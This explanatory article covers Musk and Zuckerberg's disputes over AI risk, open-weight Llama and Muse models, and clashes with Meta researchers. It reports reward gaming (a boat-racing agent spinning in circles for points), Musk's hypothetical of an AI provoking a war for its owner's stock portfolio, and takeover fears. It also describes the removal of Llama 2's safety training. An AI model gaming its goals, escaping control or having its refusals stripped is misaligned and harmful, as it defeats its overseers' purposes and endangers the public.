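# Elon Musk on Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's AI since the 2017 "limited understanding" tweet

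## What Musk and Zuckerberg each claimed in July 2017

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have disagreed in public about artificial intelligence (AI) since July 2017. That month Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021), called predictions of an AI doomsday irresponsible. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". They mostly disagree about whether superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything, poses an existential risk, a chance that AI destroys humanity or permanently takes control from it. Musk also clashed with Facebook's head of AI in 2020, and in 2023 he was among the 1,100 signatories of an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems (Fortune, 2023).

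Both men had a large stake in AI by 2017. Musk's interest began with a warning from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the London AI lab DeepMind. According to *The control key* (2023), Musk was explaining that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilization threatened life on Earth, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. Musk decided that Hassabis might be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind. In December 2015 he helped found OpenAI, then a non-profit lab. Fortune (2015) reported that its founders said they would spend up to $1 billion on research that others could share. Musk was OpenAI's co-chairman in July 2017. He also needed AI for Tesla's self-driving features.

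Zuckerberg had started Facebook's AI research group in 2013 and hired Yann LeCun to run it. LeCun was one of the pioneers of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Schroepfer (2015), Facebook's chief technology officer, reported in *New Milestones in Artificial Intelligence Research* that the group had built a system that picked out the objects in a photograph 30 percent faster than earlier ones, with a tenth of the training data. Zuckerberg had also built an AI assistant, Jarvis, for his house.

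### From a dinner in 2014 to the tweet

Musk and Zuckerberg had argued about the dangers of AI in private before they did so in public. On 19 November 2014, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto, California, with two of Facebook's leading AI researchers and two other executives. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018), a New York Times article, gave the first public account of the dinner. Musk had written that August that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes", and Zuckerberg thought he was an alarmist. The Facebook group tried to change Musk's mind over dinner but failed. LeCun recalled Musk telling the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of good AI researchers he could hire for Tesla's self-driving project.

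On 15 July 2017, Musk told a meeting of US state governors in Providence, Rhode Island, that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Fortune, 2017) and that government should regulate it early.

Eight days later, on Sunday 23 July, Zuckerberg answered viewers' questions live on Facebook. One viewer had seen an interview in which Musk named AI as his largest fear, and asked for Zuckerberg's opinion. Clifford reported for CNBC that Zuckerberg read the question aloud. He therefore knew whose views he was answering, but he did not name anyone in his reply. He spoke of "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called this "pretty irresponsible".

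Early on Tuesday 25 July, Musk replied to a Twitter user who had tagged him in a post with a local business paper's headline, which said Zuckerberg had blasted Musk's warnings as "pretty irresponsible". Musk wrote: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." It is unknown whether he had watched the broadcast. The headline presented Zuckerberg's complaint about naysayers in general as an attack on Musk by name. Another user then asked Musk for a well-written blog post with strong arguments to win over sceptics, and he answered that a movie on the subject was coming soon (Samuelson, 2017, *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*).

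That evening Zuckerberg published a post congratulating Facebook's researchers on a best-paper award at a leading computer vision conference and explaining why he was optimistic about AI. He did not mention Musk. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, took the mention of the award as a hint that Zuckerberg's understanding was not as limited as Musk had claimed.

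### Musk's case for early regulation

Musk made his argument in his speech to the governors, not in his tweet. In the transcript reproduced in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, Brian Sandoval, then governor of Nevada, begins by asking about robots and jobs. Musk said that robots would eventually do everything better than people, himself included, but he spent most of his answer on a danger he thought worse than unemployment.

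Musk argued that machines smarter than people could turn against them without hating anyone. GeekWire's *Elon Musk at NGA meeting* reported the example he gave the governors. An AI whose only goal was to raise the value of a portfolio heavy in defence stocks could invent news stories, fake emails, steer a passenger jet over a conflict zone and then tell the combatants that an enemy aircraft was coming. The resulting war would raise the value of the stocks, as the AI's owner had asked. Musk stressed that he did not think anything of the kind had happened. A much smaller case had occurred at his own laboratory, OpenAI, which trained a system to score points in a boat-racing video game. Metz describes how the system scored them by spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming the other boats. The game shows that a system can satisfy the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose, but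 Musk still had to assume that a future system would be capable enough to start a war.

Musk also argued that car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food harm some people but not society as a whole. Society can therefore survive the usual slow path to regulation, in which bad things happen, the public protests, companies resist, and an agency is created years later. But if the first serious AI accident could end civilization, nobody would be left to learn from it, so in his view regulation would be useless unless it came first.

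Musk then explained why he did not expect companies to slow down by themselves. He said a firm that holds back while its competitor builds AI will get crushed, and its shareholders will want to know why it isn't moving faster. He argued that only a regulator with power over all the companies can tell them to pause, check that the work is safe, and then let them go on. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency for air safety, which he thought even committed libertarians would not want to abolish.

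The argument is coherent, and the point about racing does not depend on robots. But Musk gave the governors no date by which the dangerous machines might arrive, and he did not say what a regulator should test for, which matters if the regulator is to decide when work may resume. By early August he was asking for less. In *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, Korosec (2017) noted a dose of pragmatism in his latest remarks.

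### Zuckerberg's case against delay

Zuckerberg said AI would save lives. World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* quotes his broadcast. He said AI was already helping doctors diagnose illness and match patients with the right drugs, and that it would make cars safer than human drivers do. He expected many such improvements within five to ten years. He argued that slowing AI development would delay them, and that in the meantime people would die on the roads or of diseases a machine would have caught. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* reports that he did not see how anyone could argue for that "in good conscience".

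Musk could reply that a check on superintelligence need not delay safer cars. He was building self-driving cars himself, and in 2018 he scolded reporters for ignoring the deaths that such cars could prevent. Zuckerberg's post that evening contains an answer that the broadcast lacked. City A.M.'s *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are embroiled in a geeky spat* reprints the passage, in which he says that advances in basic research improve systems in many fields at once, from diagnosis and driving to Facebook's news feed. If the same methods serve all of them, a regulator cannot easily stop the dangerous research and leave the useful research alone, and a general pause would lead to preventable deaths.

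Zuckerberg said in the broadcast that technology can be used for good or bad, and that people must be careful about what they build, how they build it and how others will use it. *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’* (Lui, 2017) called this a word of caution. Zuckerberg meant that the people building the technology should take care as they go, which works for harms that a company can notice and then repair. Musk's point was that some harms would leave no chance of repair, and Zuckerberg did not address this. He also described people who want to slow AI down as "arguing against AI", which makes them sound as if they want to abolish it.

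LeCun made the better case for Facebook's side. In a comment on the quarrel, which City A.M. also quotes, he moved the aviation comparison to 1870. People knew by then that powered flight was possible in principle, but nobody knew how to build a controllable aircraft and the first was three decades away, so an FAA founded that year would have had nothing to inspect. LeCun added that almost everyone he knew thought it crazy or hugely premature to call for regulation because superintelligent AI might soon take over. His objection depends on when superintelligence will arrive, which Musk did not say. If it is many decades off, regulating now loses lives for very little benefit. If it might come sooner, or with little warning, waiting for it to appear before regulating is the mistake that Musk described to the governors.

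### Two ways to read "limited"

"The subject" in Musk's tweet could mean how AI works or what its dangers are. Journalists read it differently, apparently without noticing the ambiguity. *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017), a report from the news agency AFP, said Musk had called Zuckerberg's knowledge of AI limited, and Solon (2017), in *Killer robots?* for the Guardian, wrote of Zuckerberg's knowledge of the field. *Elon Musk dismisses Mark Zuckerberg’s understanding of AI threat as ‘limited’* took the tweet to be about the dangers, as its title shows. It also reported that Musk had linked approvingly to an essay by the writer Tim Urban on the threat of superintelligent AI. That link and the headline Musk was answering, which was about his warnings, both suggest he meant the dangers.

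The insult is weak as a remark about how AI works. It may have been fair, since Zuckerberg was not an AI researcher and a later account on the site OODA Loop suggests that he paid little attention to his laboratory after setting it up. But Musk was not an AI researcher either. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made this point a week earlier at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saying that those who issue such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", as reported in Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. Zuckerberg could also ask LeCun, who knew as much about neural networks as anyone and agreed with him. The prize-winning paper is a similarly limited defence, since it showed that Facebook employed good researchers but not that Zuckerberg understood AI.

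Musk's tweet is more convincing as a remark about Zuckerberg's understanding of the dangers. Zuckerberg said in the broadcast that he did not understand the doomsday talk, and that he had "a hard time wrapping my head around" calls to slow down. He no doubt meant this as a figure of speech, but his answer does treat the danger as people misusing a tool, while Musk was describing a machine that pursues its goal in ways its owner never intended. Someone who had understood that argument and rejected it would have said where it fails, as LeCun did in a paragraph. Even on this reading, though, the tweet proves little, because LeCun understood the worry and still thought it premature. Zuckerberg may have reached the same conclusion for the same reasons and left them out of a broadcast he made while cooking a brisket. Musk needed to show otherwise but offered only a movie.

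Musk's tweet began, "I've talked to Mark about this". SlashGear's *Billionaire AI Battle* noted at the time that he might mean an earlier meeting or a conversation since the broadcast. The two had discussed the matter at least once, at some length, at a 2014 dinner with experts present, so Musk knew something of Zuckerberg's views. Whether he judged them fairly can't be confirmed from what is known of the dinner. The published account relies on LeCun, who worked for Zuckerberg, and neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the evening in detail. The account includes one sentence from Musk and nothing Zuckerberg said. There is also no evidence that the tweet referred to that dinner, which had taken place more than two and a half years earlier.

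### How researchers judged the quarrel

Most of the AI researchers whom reporters asked in July 2017 disagreed with Musk. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* collected several of their answers. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called Musk's fear a distraction from what AI would do to jobs and weapons, and said the field needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales found Musk alarmist. Most of the 300 leading researchers he had surveyed thought machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away. But Walsh did not share Zuckerberg's optimism either, and wanted immediate regulation of the "stupid AI" that already existed: biased algorithms, autonomous weapons, and companies with too much personal data.

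These judgements rely heavily on forecasts, and the field's recent forecasts had been poor. In January 2016, DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo, a program that had beaten a professional at the board game Go. Two weeks earlier, LeCun had said that such a machine was unlikely to exist. Even top researchers had expected it to take another decade. One bad guess about a board game weakens the claim that experts would see superintelligence coming, though it doesn't mean superintelligence is imminent.

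Metz returned to the question in June 2018 and found opinion more divided. That March, at a private conference held by Amazon and its founder, Jeff Bezos, in Palm Springs, Brooks had argued with the writer Sam Harris about AI's dangers, and Etzioni had taken the microphone to support Brooks. Etzioni said that Musk's allies were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the idea of worrying now about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument". His description was debatable even then, because DeepMind and OpenAI both had groups working on AI safety, and leaders of both laboratories thought the kind of learning behind AlphaGo could lead to superintelligence. By 2023 it was out of date. Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, was asked that year how likely AI was to wipe out humanity,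 and answered, "That's not inconceivable." Digital Trends reported his remark alongside LeCun's continued dismissal of the idea.

Zuckerberg sounded less sure by April 2018, when he told Congress that many of Facebook's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand" and that this would be a central question for the next decade.

Hassabis, who had first warned Musk about the danger, thought in 2018 that both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were extreme. He told Metz that the threat had not arrived but might become serious "in the decades to come", and that researchers should use the time before then to prepare for it.

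## Musk's praise for Llama and the dispute over open weights

In February 2023 Meta launched Llama, a family of language models whose weights outsiders could obtain and run. The launch raised a second question for Musk and Zuckerberg, whether powerful models should be freely available, and they agreed on it more than they had on superintelligence. In 2024 Musk praised two Llama releases and credited Zuckerberg for opening one of them.

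### What releasing weights allows

A language model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how it responds to users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their best models private and sell access, which lets them watch for abuse, cut off a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model. If a company publishes the weights instead, anyone can download, inspect and modify the model, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*. A hospital, for example, could run the model on its own machines without sending patient records elsewhere.

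A company that releases a model's weights loses its controls over the model. Safety training adjusts the weights so that the model refuses certain requests, but anyone who holds the weights can adjust them again until the refusals stop. The company also can't take the model back, because deleting its own copy doesn't affect the copies on other people's computers. Meta learned this with the first Llama, whose weights it offered only to researchers who applied. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on a public forum, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop them from spreading.

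Musk and Zuckerberg both call this kind of release "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says Llama's licence does not qualify. Under its definition, a licence cannot discriminate against groups of people or particular uses. The licence for Llama 2, released in July 2023, required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and it banned certain uses for everyone. The Initiative's separate 2024 definition of open source AI also requires the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build an equivalent system. Meta kept its training data private.

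The licence matters to businesses that want to build on Llama, but it matters much less for safety, since criminals will ignore its list of banned uses and the weights cannot be recalled under any licence.

### Zuckerberg's case for release and the 2023 Senate forum

Musk and Zuckerberg sat at opposite ends of the dais at a closed US Senate forum on AI on 13 September 2023. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said his team had cheaply stripped the safety controls from Llama 2, after which the model answered requests it should have refused. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find the same information on the internet, according to a Portland Press Herald article citing two people familiar with the meeting.

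Zuckerberg may have been right about Llama 2, but his reply did not address the missing safeguards. The reply also becomes less convincing as models improve, because a model that can plan, explain and correct a user's mistakes gives more help than a search engine.

Zuckerberg (2023) had prepared a fuller case in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*. He wanted American companies to set the technical standard that the world uses, and he noted that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi. He also argued that open release gives people and businesses access to tools that would otherwise belong to a few firms. For safety, Meta tested its models for dangerous behaviour, trained them to avoid it and worked with cloud companies that added filters. But those filters apply only when people use the model through such a company, and Harris's team had undone the training.

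Zuckerberg also said that open-source software is safer because more people look for its flaws and share fixes. This argument only partly applies to AI. Nobody can read a model's weights to find and correct a flaw the way a programmer can with code, and a developer who fixes a dangerous model can't make everyone with a copy replace it. Outsiders can still learn a good deal by experimenting on their own copy.

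Zuckerberg told the senators that Meta's leaders were "not zealots" and did not open everything. He said Meta would reconsider if AI systems came close to superintelligence. *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023) observed that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests. Musk spoke to reporters about the chance that AI would kill everyone.

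Zuckerberg returned to the subject on 23 July 2024 in an essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", published alongside a new model, Llama 3.1. Business Insider's *Elon Musk has finally found something that he can agree with* (2024) quotes his view that open source AI "will be safer than the alternatives". He distinguished unintended harm from deliberate misuse. Unintended harm included bad health advice and the kind of disaster Musk had described to the governors in 2017, in which a system pursues its goal at humanity's expense. He thought wide scrutiny would make such failures less likely. He relied on a balance of power to counter deliberate misuse. If everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their far greater computing power to hold off individual criminals.

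That is plausible for fraud, where a bank with more computers can catch most of the criminals' messages, but it is less reassuring for an attack that only has to succeed once. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of open release worry about cyberattacks and biological threats as well as misinformation. Once the weights are public, a developer that discovers such a use cannot cut off the attacker's access.

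Zuckerberg also had a commercial reason to favour releasing the weights. Meta makes its money from advertising, so giving Llama away did not, as he put it, "undercut our revenue", whereas OpenAI would have been giving away its main product.

### Musk's view of open models and his quarrel with OpenAI

Musk came to the debate over open weights through his criticism of OpenAI. In February 2023 he wrote that he had given OpenAI its name because he meant it to be open source, but that it had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft".

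That November, after the British government's AI safety summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak asked Musk about open models. IoT World Today's *Elon Musk Calls AI Force for Good at AI Safety Summit* reports that Musk put them six to twelve months behind closed ones. He considered this a large gap given how fast AI was improving, and thought it "might be actually an okay situation". He had "a slight bias towards open source" because people could at least see what was going on. But he also wondered whether anyone really knows what is going on inside an AI system, open or not. That doubt applies equally to Zuckerberg's argument that people can scrutinize open models.

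Musk went further the same month in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he first said that nobody could run AGI, a system able to do any intellectual task a human can, on a PC in the basement, "at least not yet". He then said he was "generally in favor of open sourcing", perhaps after a delay of about six months. He again used OpenAI as his example, calling its change to a closed, profit-seeking company "not good karma", and did not mention Meta in this part of the interview. He also questioned how much releasing weights discloses, since they are a giant file of numbers and most of the software work goes into choosing the data. The Open Source Initiative makes much the same complaint about Llama.

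A delay would give a developer time to notice dangerous behaviour before the weights spread. Musk did not say what should happen if the developer found any. He also did not explain how his preference fit with his 2017 call for a regulator that could tell AI companies to pause. Such a regulator could order OpenAI to switch off a model on its own servers, but it could not shut down a model already copied to thousands of private computers.

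At the end of February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had broken its founding agreement, partly by ceasing to make its work open. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) follows the argument that the lawsuit set off among investors. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had put $50 million into OpenAI, dismissed the suit as "sour grapes". He asked Marc Andreessen, who supports open AI, whether he would "open source the Manhattan Project". Andreessen answered that the laboratories' security was so poor that China was probably downloading their research every night, and Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's work. If they were right, keeping weights closed does less to stop a hostile government than an ordinary criminal.

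OpenAI's public reply to the lawsuit damaged Musk's position. It included a January 2016 email in which Ilya Sutskever, then its research director, told Musk that the laboratory should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. Musk answered, "Yup", accepting the same reservation that Zuckerberg later put to the Senate. The email does not show that Musk agreed to a company run for Microsoft's profit, which was the other half of his complaint.

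Musk's company, xAI, released the code and weights of its first model, Grok-1, on 17 March 2024, less than three weeks after he sued. Willison (2024) reported in *Grok-1 code and model weights release* that the model had 314 billion parameters and needed very powerful hardware to run. Its licence, Apache 2, satisfies the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software, so xAI gave users more freedom than Meta did. But xAI disclosed almost nothing about the training data. It dated the model to October 2023, so the release came about five months later, close to the delay Musk had suggested to Fridman. xAI had not fine-tuned Grok-1 for any particular task, so the released model lacked the kind of safety training that Harris's team had removed from Llama 2.

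### What Musk said about Llama in 2024

On 18 April 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3, Musk wrote "Not bad" on X. VentureBeat treated this as high praise from a man who is hard to impress. Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former director of AI, went further and called Llama 3 "a very capable looking model". In his remark, Musk conceded that Meta had built something competent, but he did not mention the model's open weights or Zuckerberg.

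He was more generous on 23 July, when Meta released Llama 3.1 and Karpathy posted about it. "It is impressive and Zuck does deserve credit for open-sourcing," Musk replied, this time praising the decision as well as the model. This was consistent with his earlier statements to Sunak and Fridman that he leaned towards openness.

However, Llama 3.1 did not fit Musk's earlier reasoning. Meta claimed that the model could outperform GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model. If it could, the gap of six to twelve months that had reassured Musk in November had almost closed. Meta also published the weights on the day it announced the model, without the six-month delay Musk had suggested. Musk raised neither point. He had said only "perhaps" about the delay, so he may never have held to it firmly.

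Musk complimented Zuckerberg a second time that day. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Agrees With Arch-Rival Mark Zuckerberg* (2024) reports that he replied "+1 for Zuck" after an X user shared a passage from the new essay in which Zuckerberg criticised closed developers for lobbying against open source. Musk was agreeing with a complaint about their competitors, which someone who thought open weights too dangerous to release could also have done. He also had a grievance against OpenAI, the best-known closed developer. He withdrew his lawsuit against it in June and filed a new one in August.

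Musk did not discuss in any of these posts whether AI might escape human control, which was probably what he meant when he called Zuckerberg's understanding limited. He could approve of Llama's release and still think Zuckerberg was wrong about superintelligence.

### What Meta and xAI released afterwards

Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025 and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, but held it back. On 30 July Zuckerberg published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, in which he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". He still wanted to share its benefits as widely as possible, but wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". This was a retreat from his essay of the year before, though it was what he had told the Senate he would do if superintelligence came close. The Muse models replaced Llama, and Meta at first withheld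 the weights of its large model, Muse Spark.

Musk announced the open-weight release of Grok 2.5 less than a month after the letter. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quotes his post, which called it "our best model last year" and said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. The terms were tighter than Grok-1's. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, the new licence required commercial users to follow xAI's guidelines and barred anyone from using the model to train other large AI models. Meta's licence had a similar restriction on training until Meta loosened it with Llama 3.1. By August 2025, xAI was offering an old model on terms that the Open Source Initiative would reject for the same kind of reason as Llama's.

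Grok 3 was due to be open-sourced around February 2026. That month, when a user on X asked whether xAI would do so, Musk answered "Yes" (TechBriefly, 2026). An undated article, *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open sourcing Grok 3*, later described users' complaints that he had missed his date and that the model was still closed. Whether xAI has released the weights since is unclear. In July 2026 it published the code of Grok Build, a programming tool, after users discovered that it could upload whole directories of their files to the company's servers. Willison reported that one user had lost control of passwords and private photographs this way. The published code helps people check what the tool does with their files, but it does not let them run Grok.

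Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day. According to Nolan's summary, he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models had to compete with China's. Nolan suggested that Meta might also be trying to regain momentum, because its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

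Zuckerberg had told the Senate that the approach of superintelligence might be a reason to release less. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he now warned against letting control of superintelligence become too concentrated, which is an argument for wider release. The newspaper also quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter that Musk had signed. Aguirre asked what made Meta think that anyone "could control something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". Musk had made much the same objection in 2017. Zuckerberg's argument about concentrated power does not answer it, because sharing a system widely does not make it controllable.

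Meta kept its promise on 15 October. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the model, now called Muse Spark Open, is the one Zuckerberg had promised. It has 816 billion parameters, and Meta gave it extra safety training because the weights would be public. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that it runs at home on two desktop computers. Musk had told Fridman three years earlier that nobody could run AGI on a basement PC. Muse Spark Open is not AGI, but a capable model can now run on desktop hardware, which weakens his first reason for not worrying about open weights.

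The new licence has "limited commercial terms" and lets many developers, though evidently not all, use the model for free. Meta did not open its strongest model either. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) notes that, by Meta's account, the open model was less capable than Muse Wonder, released three days earlier. Musk had followed a similar policy with Grok 2.5, although Meta's open model was far closer to the company's best.

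It is not known whether Musk commented on Llama 4 or on Meta's retreat from openness in 2025. He did support open-weight models more generally in July 2026, when Meta joined Microsoft, Palantir and other companies in a letter asking American policymakers to promote them. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, shared the letter in the first post on his new X account. The letter's text, given in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights to the open-source software of the 1980s. Musk did not sign the letter, but he wrote, "Jensen is right … This has my full support," according to The National (2026). In the words the newspaper quoted, he credited Huang and did not mention Zuckerberg.

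## Musk on Meta's researchers, and on Zuckerberg as rival and possible partner

In May 2020 Jérôme Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, wrote on Twitter that Musk had "no idea what he is talking about" when it came to AI, a criticism similar to Musk's 2017 remark that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Pesenti added that there was "no such thing as AGI" and that the field was nowhere near matching human intelligence. Musk replied, "Facebook sucks."

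### Pesenti's argument about the wrong risks

Pesenti was responding to a CNBC report on Musk's reputation among AI researchers. *Elon Musk tweets 'Facebook sucks' at company's Head of AI after criticism* (Smith, 2020) quotes several of the people CNBC had interviewed anonymously. One AI executive said that a large part of the field considered Musk "a negative distraction" because he swung between warning about AI and hyping AGI, which gave the public an unrealistic idea of what the technology could do. A researcher at a British university disliked his "nonsense" but admitted that he "then delivers such extraordinary things".

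Pesenti gave his reasons in a second post, which the technology site TNW reproduced. He called AGI a meaningless concept and objected to the idea that it was "gonna be upon us very quickly". He accepted that AI carried many risks, but said Musk talked about the wrong ones. He said the fear of machines taking over distracted people from real issues such as fairness, including whether a system that screens job applicants treats men and women equally. Etzioni had similarly complained in 2017 that such fears distracted people from AI's effects on jobs and its use in weapons.

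Pesenti was right that nobody had built AGI in 2020, and his objection to the term still has some merit. The best AI systems of late 2026 outdo most experts at much of mathematics and programming but are less reliable at other work, so it is hard to say when they would count as general. But his forecast has held up poorly. "Nowhere near" suggested a long wait, and five years later Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was in sight.

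The complaint about distraction depends partly on that forecast. Worrying about a takeover may well waste attention that could go to present harms if powerful AI is many decades away, but people need to deal with both if powerful AI is close. Pesenti did not show that Musk's warnings had taken money or attention from work on fairness.

Musk didn't answer any of this. Pesenti said that his opinion was personal, but that LeCun and another Facebook researcher, Edward Grefenstette, shared it. LeCun pointed out that Tesla's engineers needed PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks that Facebook's AI laboratory had mostly developed. That was a good reply to "Facebook sucks", but it didn't show that Musk misunderstood AI. Musk also had an older quarrel with the company. Rogers, writing for Fox News, recalled that Musk had removed Tesla's and SpaceX's Facebook pages in 2018 over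 the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which concerned the misuse of Facebook users' data.

### The quarrel with LeCun in 2024

Musk and Zuckerberg became direct competitors in social media after Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022 and Meta launched Threads, a similar service, in July 2023. That summer they goaded each other about a cage fight, which never took place. Musk's tone towards Meta in these years therefore had causes other than AI.

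Musk's next dispute with a Meta researcher began on 27 May 2024, when he invited people to join xAI if they believed in its mission of understanding the universe. He said this required a "maximally rigorous pursuit of the truth". LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied with a mock advertisement, which Gizmodo reproduced. It recommended xAI to anyone who could stand a boss who claimed their work would be finished next year, claimed it would kill everyone and had to be paused, and claimed to want the truth while spreading conspiracy theories on his own platform.

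The two then argued about what counts as science. When LeCun said he was a scientist, not a business or product person, Musk said LeCun was "just following orders". According to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and Meta’s AI maestro Yann LeCun almost come to blows* (2024), Musk asked what research LeCun had done in the last five years. LeCun answered that he had published more than 80 technical papers since January 2022, a span of less than half those five years. Musk replied, "That's nothing, you're going soft. Try harder!"

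The number of papers shows that LeCun was still active, but not how much he contributed to each or how many of them mattered. Musk did not discuss any of them, but said that Tesla no longer made much use of convolutional neural networks, a method for recognising images that LeCun had pioneered and that is his best-known work. Even if Musk was right about Tesla, that doesn't mean LeCun had stopped keeping up with the field.

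LeCun set out his objections more fully on 2 June. Shibu (2024), in *Meta’s AI Chief Is in the Middle of a Public Clash*, compared the predictions he called "blatantly false" with what Musk had said:

| LeCun's version | What Musk had said |
|---|---|
| "1 million robotaxis by 2020" | Musk promised this to investors in 2019. |
| "AGI next year" | In April 2024 he said AI smarter than the smartest human would arrive "probably next year, within two years". |
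| "AGI will kill us all, lets pause" | In November 2023 he said there was "some chance, above zero" that AI would kill everyone. |

LeCun was plainly right about the robotaxis. Newsio's *Meta AI chief LeCun slams Elon Musk over ‘blatantly false’ predictions* (2024) noted that Tesla had not delivered one four years after the deadline. LeCun also called Musk's prediction of AGI within two years false, when that period had barely begun. It ended in April 2026 without a machine that surpassed the smartest people at everything, but AI was much closer to doing so than it had been in 2024. In the last case, LeCun treated Musk's claim that AI might kill everyone as a claim that it certainly would. The fact that AI has not done so does not refute what Musk actually claimed.

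LeCun also criticised Musk's secrecy, which he said "hampers progress and discourages talents from joining the effort". Yet he wrote in the same post, reproduced in Entireweb's *Elon Musk Is Feuding With Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun*, that he liked Musk's "positions on open source and patents". The two remarks are compatible because a company can release a model's weights without its scientists publishing their methods under their own names, which LeCun wanted so that others could check and extend those methods. He gave the example of a 2019 paper from Neuralink, Musk's brain implant company, that listed Musk as first author and "Neuralink" as second, in place of the scientists who worked there.

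Musk posted a meme mocking LeCun the same day. On 3 June he unfollowed LeCun and wrote that LeCun had been "out of touch with AI for a long time". LeCun suspected that Musk had unfollowed him for defending Anthony Fauci, the former US government infectious-disease expert whom Musk wanted prosecuted. Musk had also accused Meta's messaging service WhatsApp of exporting its users' data every night, which the head of WhatsApp denied.

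Musk praised Llama in April 2024, before this quarrel, and again in July, after it. He evidently kept his opinion of Meta's models separate from his insult to its chief scientist. He may have thought that LeCun, who said he had no part in the product side, deserved little credit for the models. He may also have been returning LeCun's insults, as he had returned Pesenti's.

### The approach over OpenAI

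By December 2024, Musk and Zuckerberg both opposed OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. Musk was suing to stop it. Meta wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asking him to block it, The Decoder reported.

On 13 December Zuckerberg warned Musk by text that the letter, which supported Musk's case, was about to become public because "someone (not us)" had leaked it. Musk answered "Ok", and Zuckerberg then said he had an idea to discuss by phone, without saying what it was. Internal Tech Emails' *Mark Zuckerberg texts Elon Musk* (2026) transcribes the messages, which became public as exhibits in Musk's lawsuit. SFist (2026) later reported that Zuckerberg had blamed somebody at Meta for the leak, but he had written "not us".

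Zuckerberg wrote to Musk again on 3 February 2025, when Musk was running the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration body that aimed to shrink the federal government. He praised DOGE's progress, said his teams were ready to remove posts that threatened its staff or exposed their private information, and offered further help. Musk reacted with a heart and asked whether Zuckerberg was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP [intellectual property] with me and some others". Zuckerberg suggested discussing it live, and Musk said he would call in the morning. The messages end there and do not show whether he called or what terms he offered.

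A week later Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. The offer had a deadline of 10 May, according to *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk’s lawyer sent to OpenAI* (Mathews, 2025). OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer.

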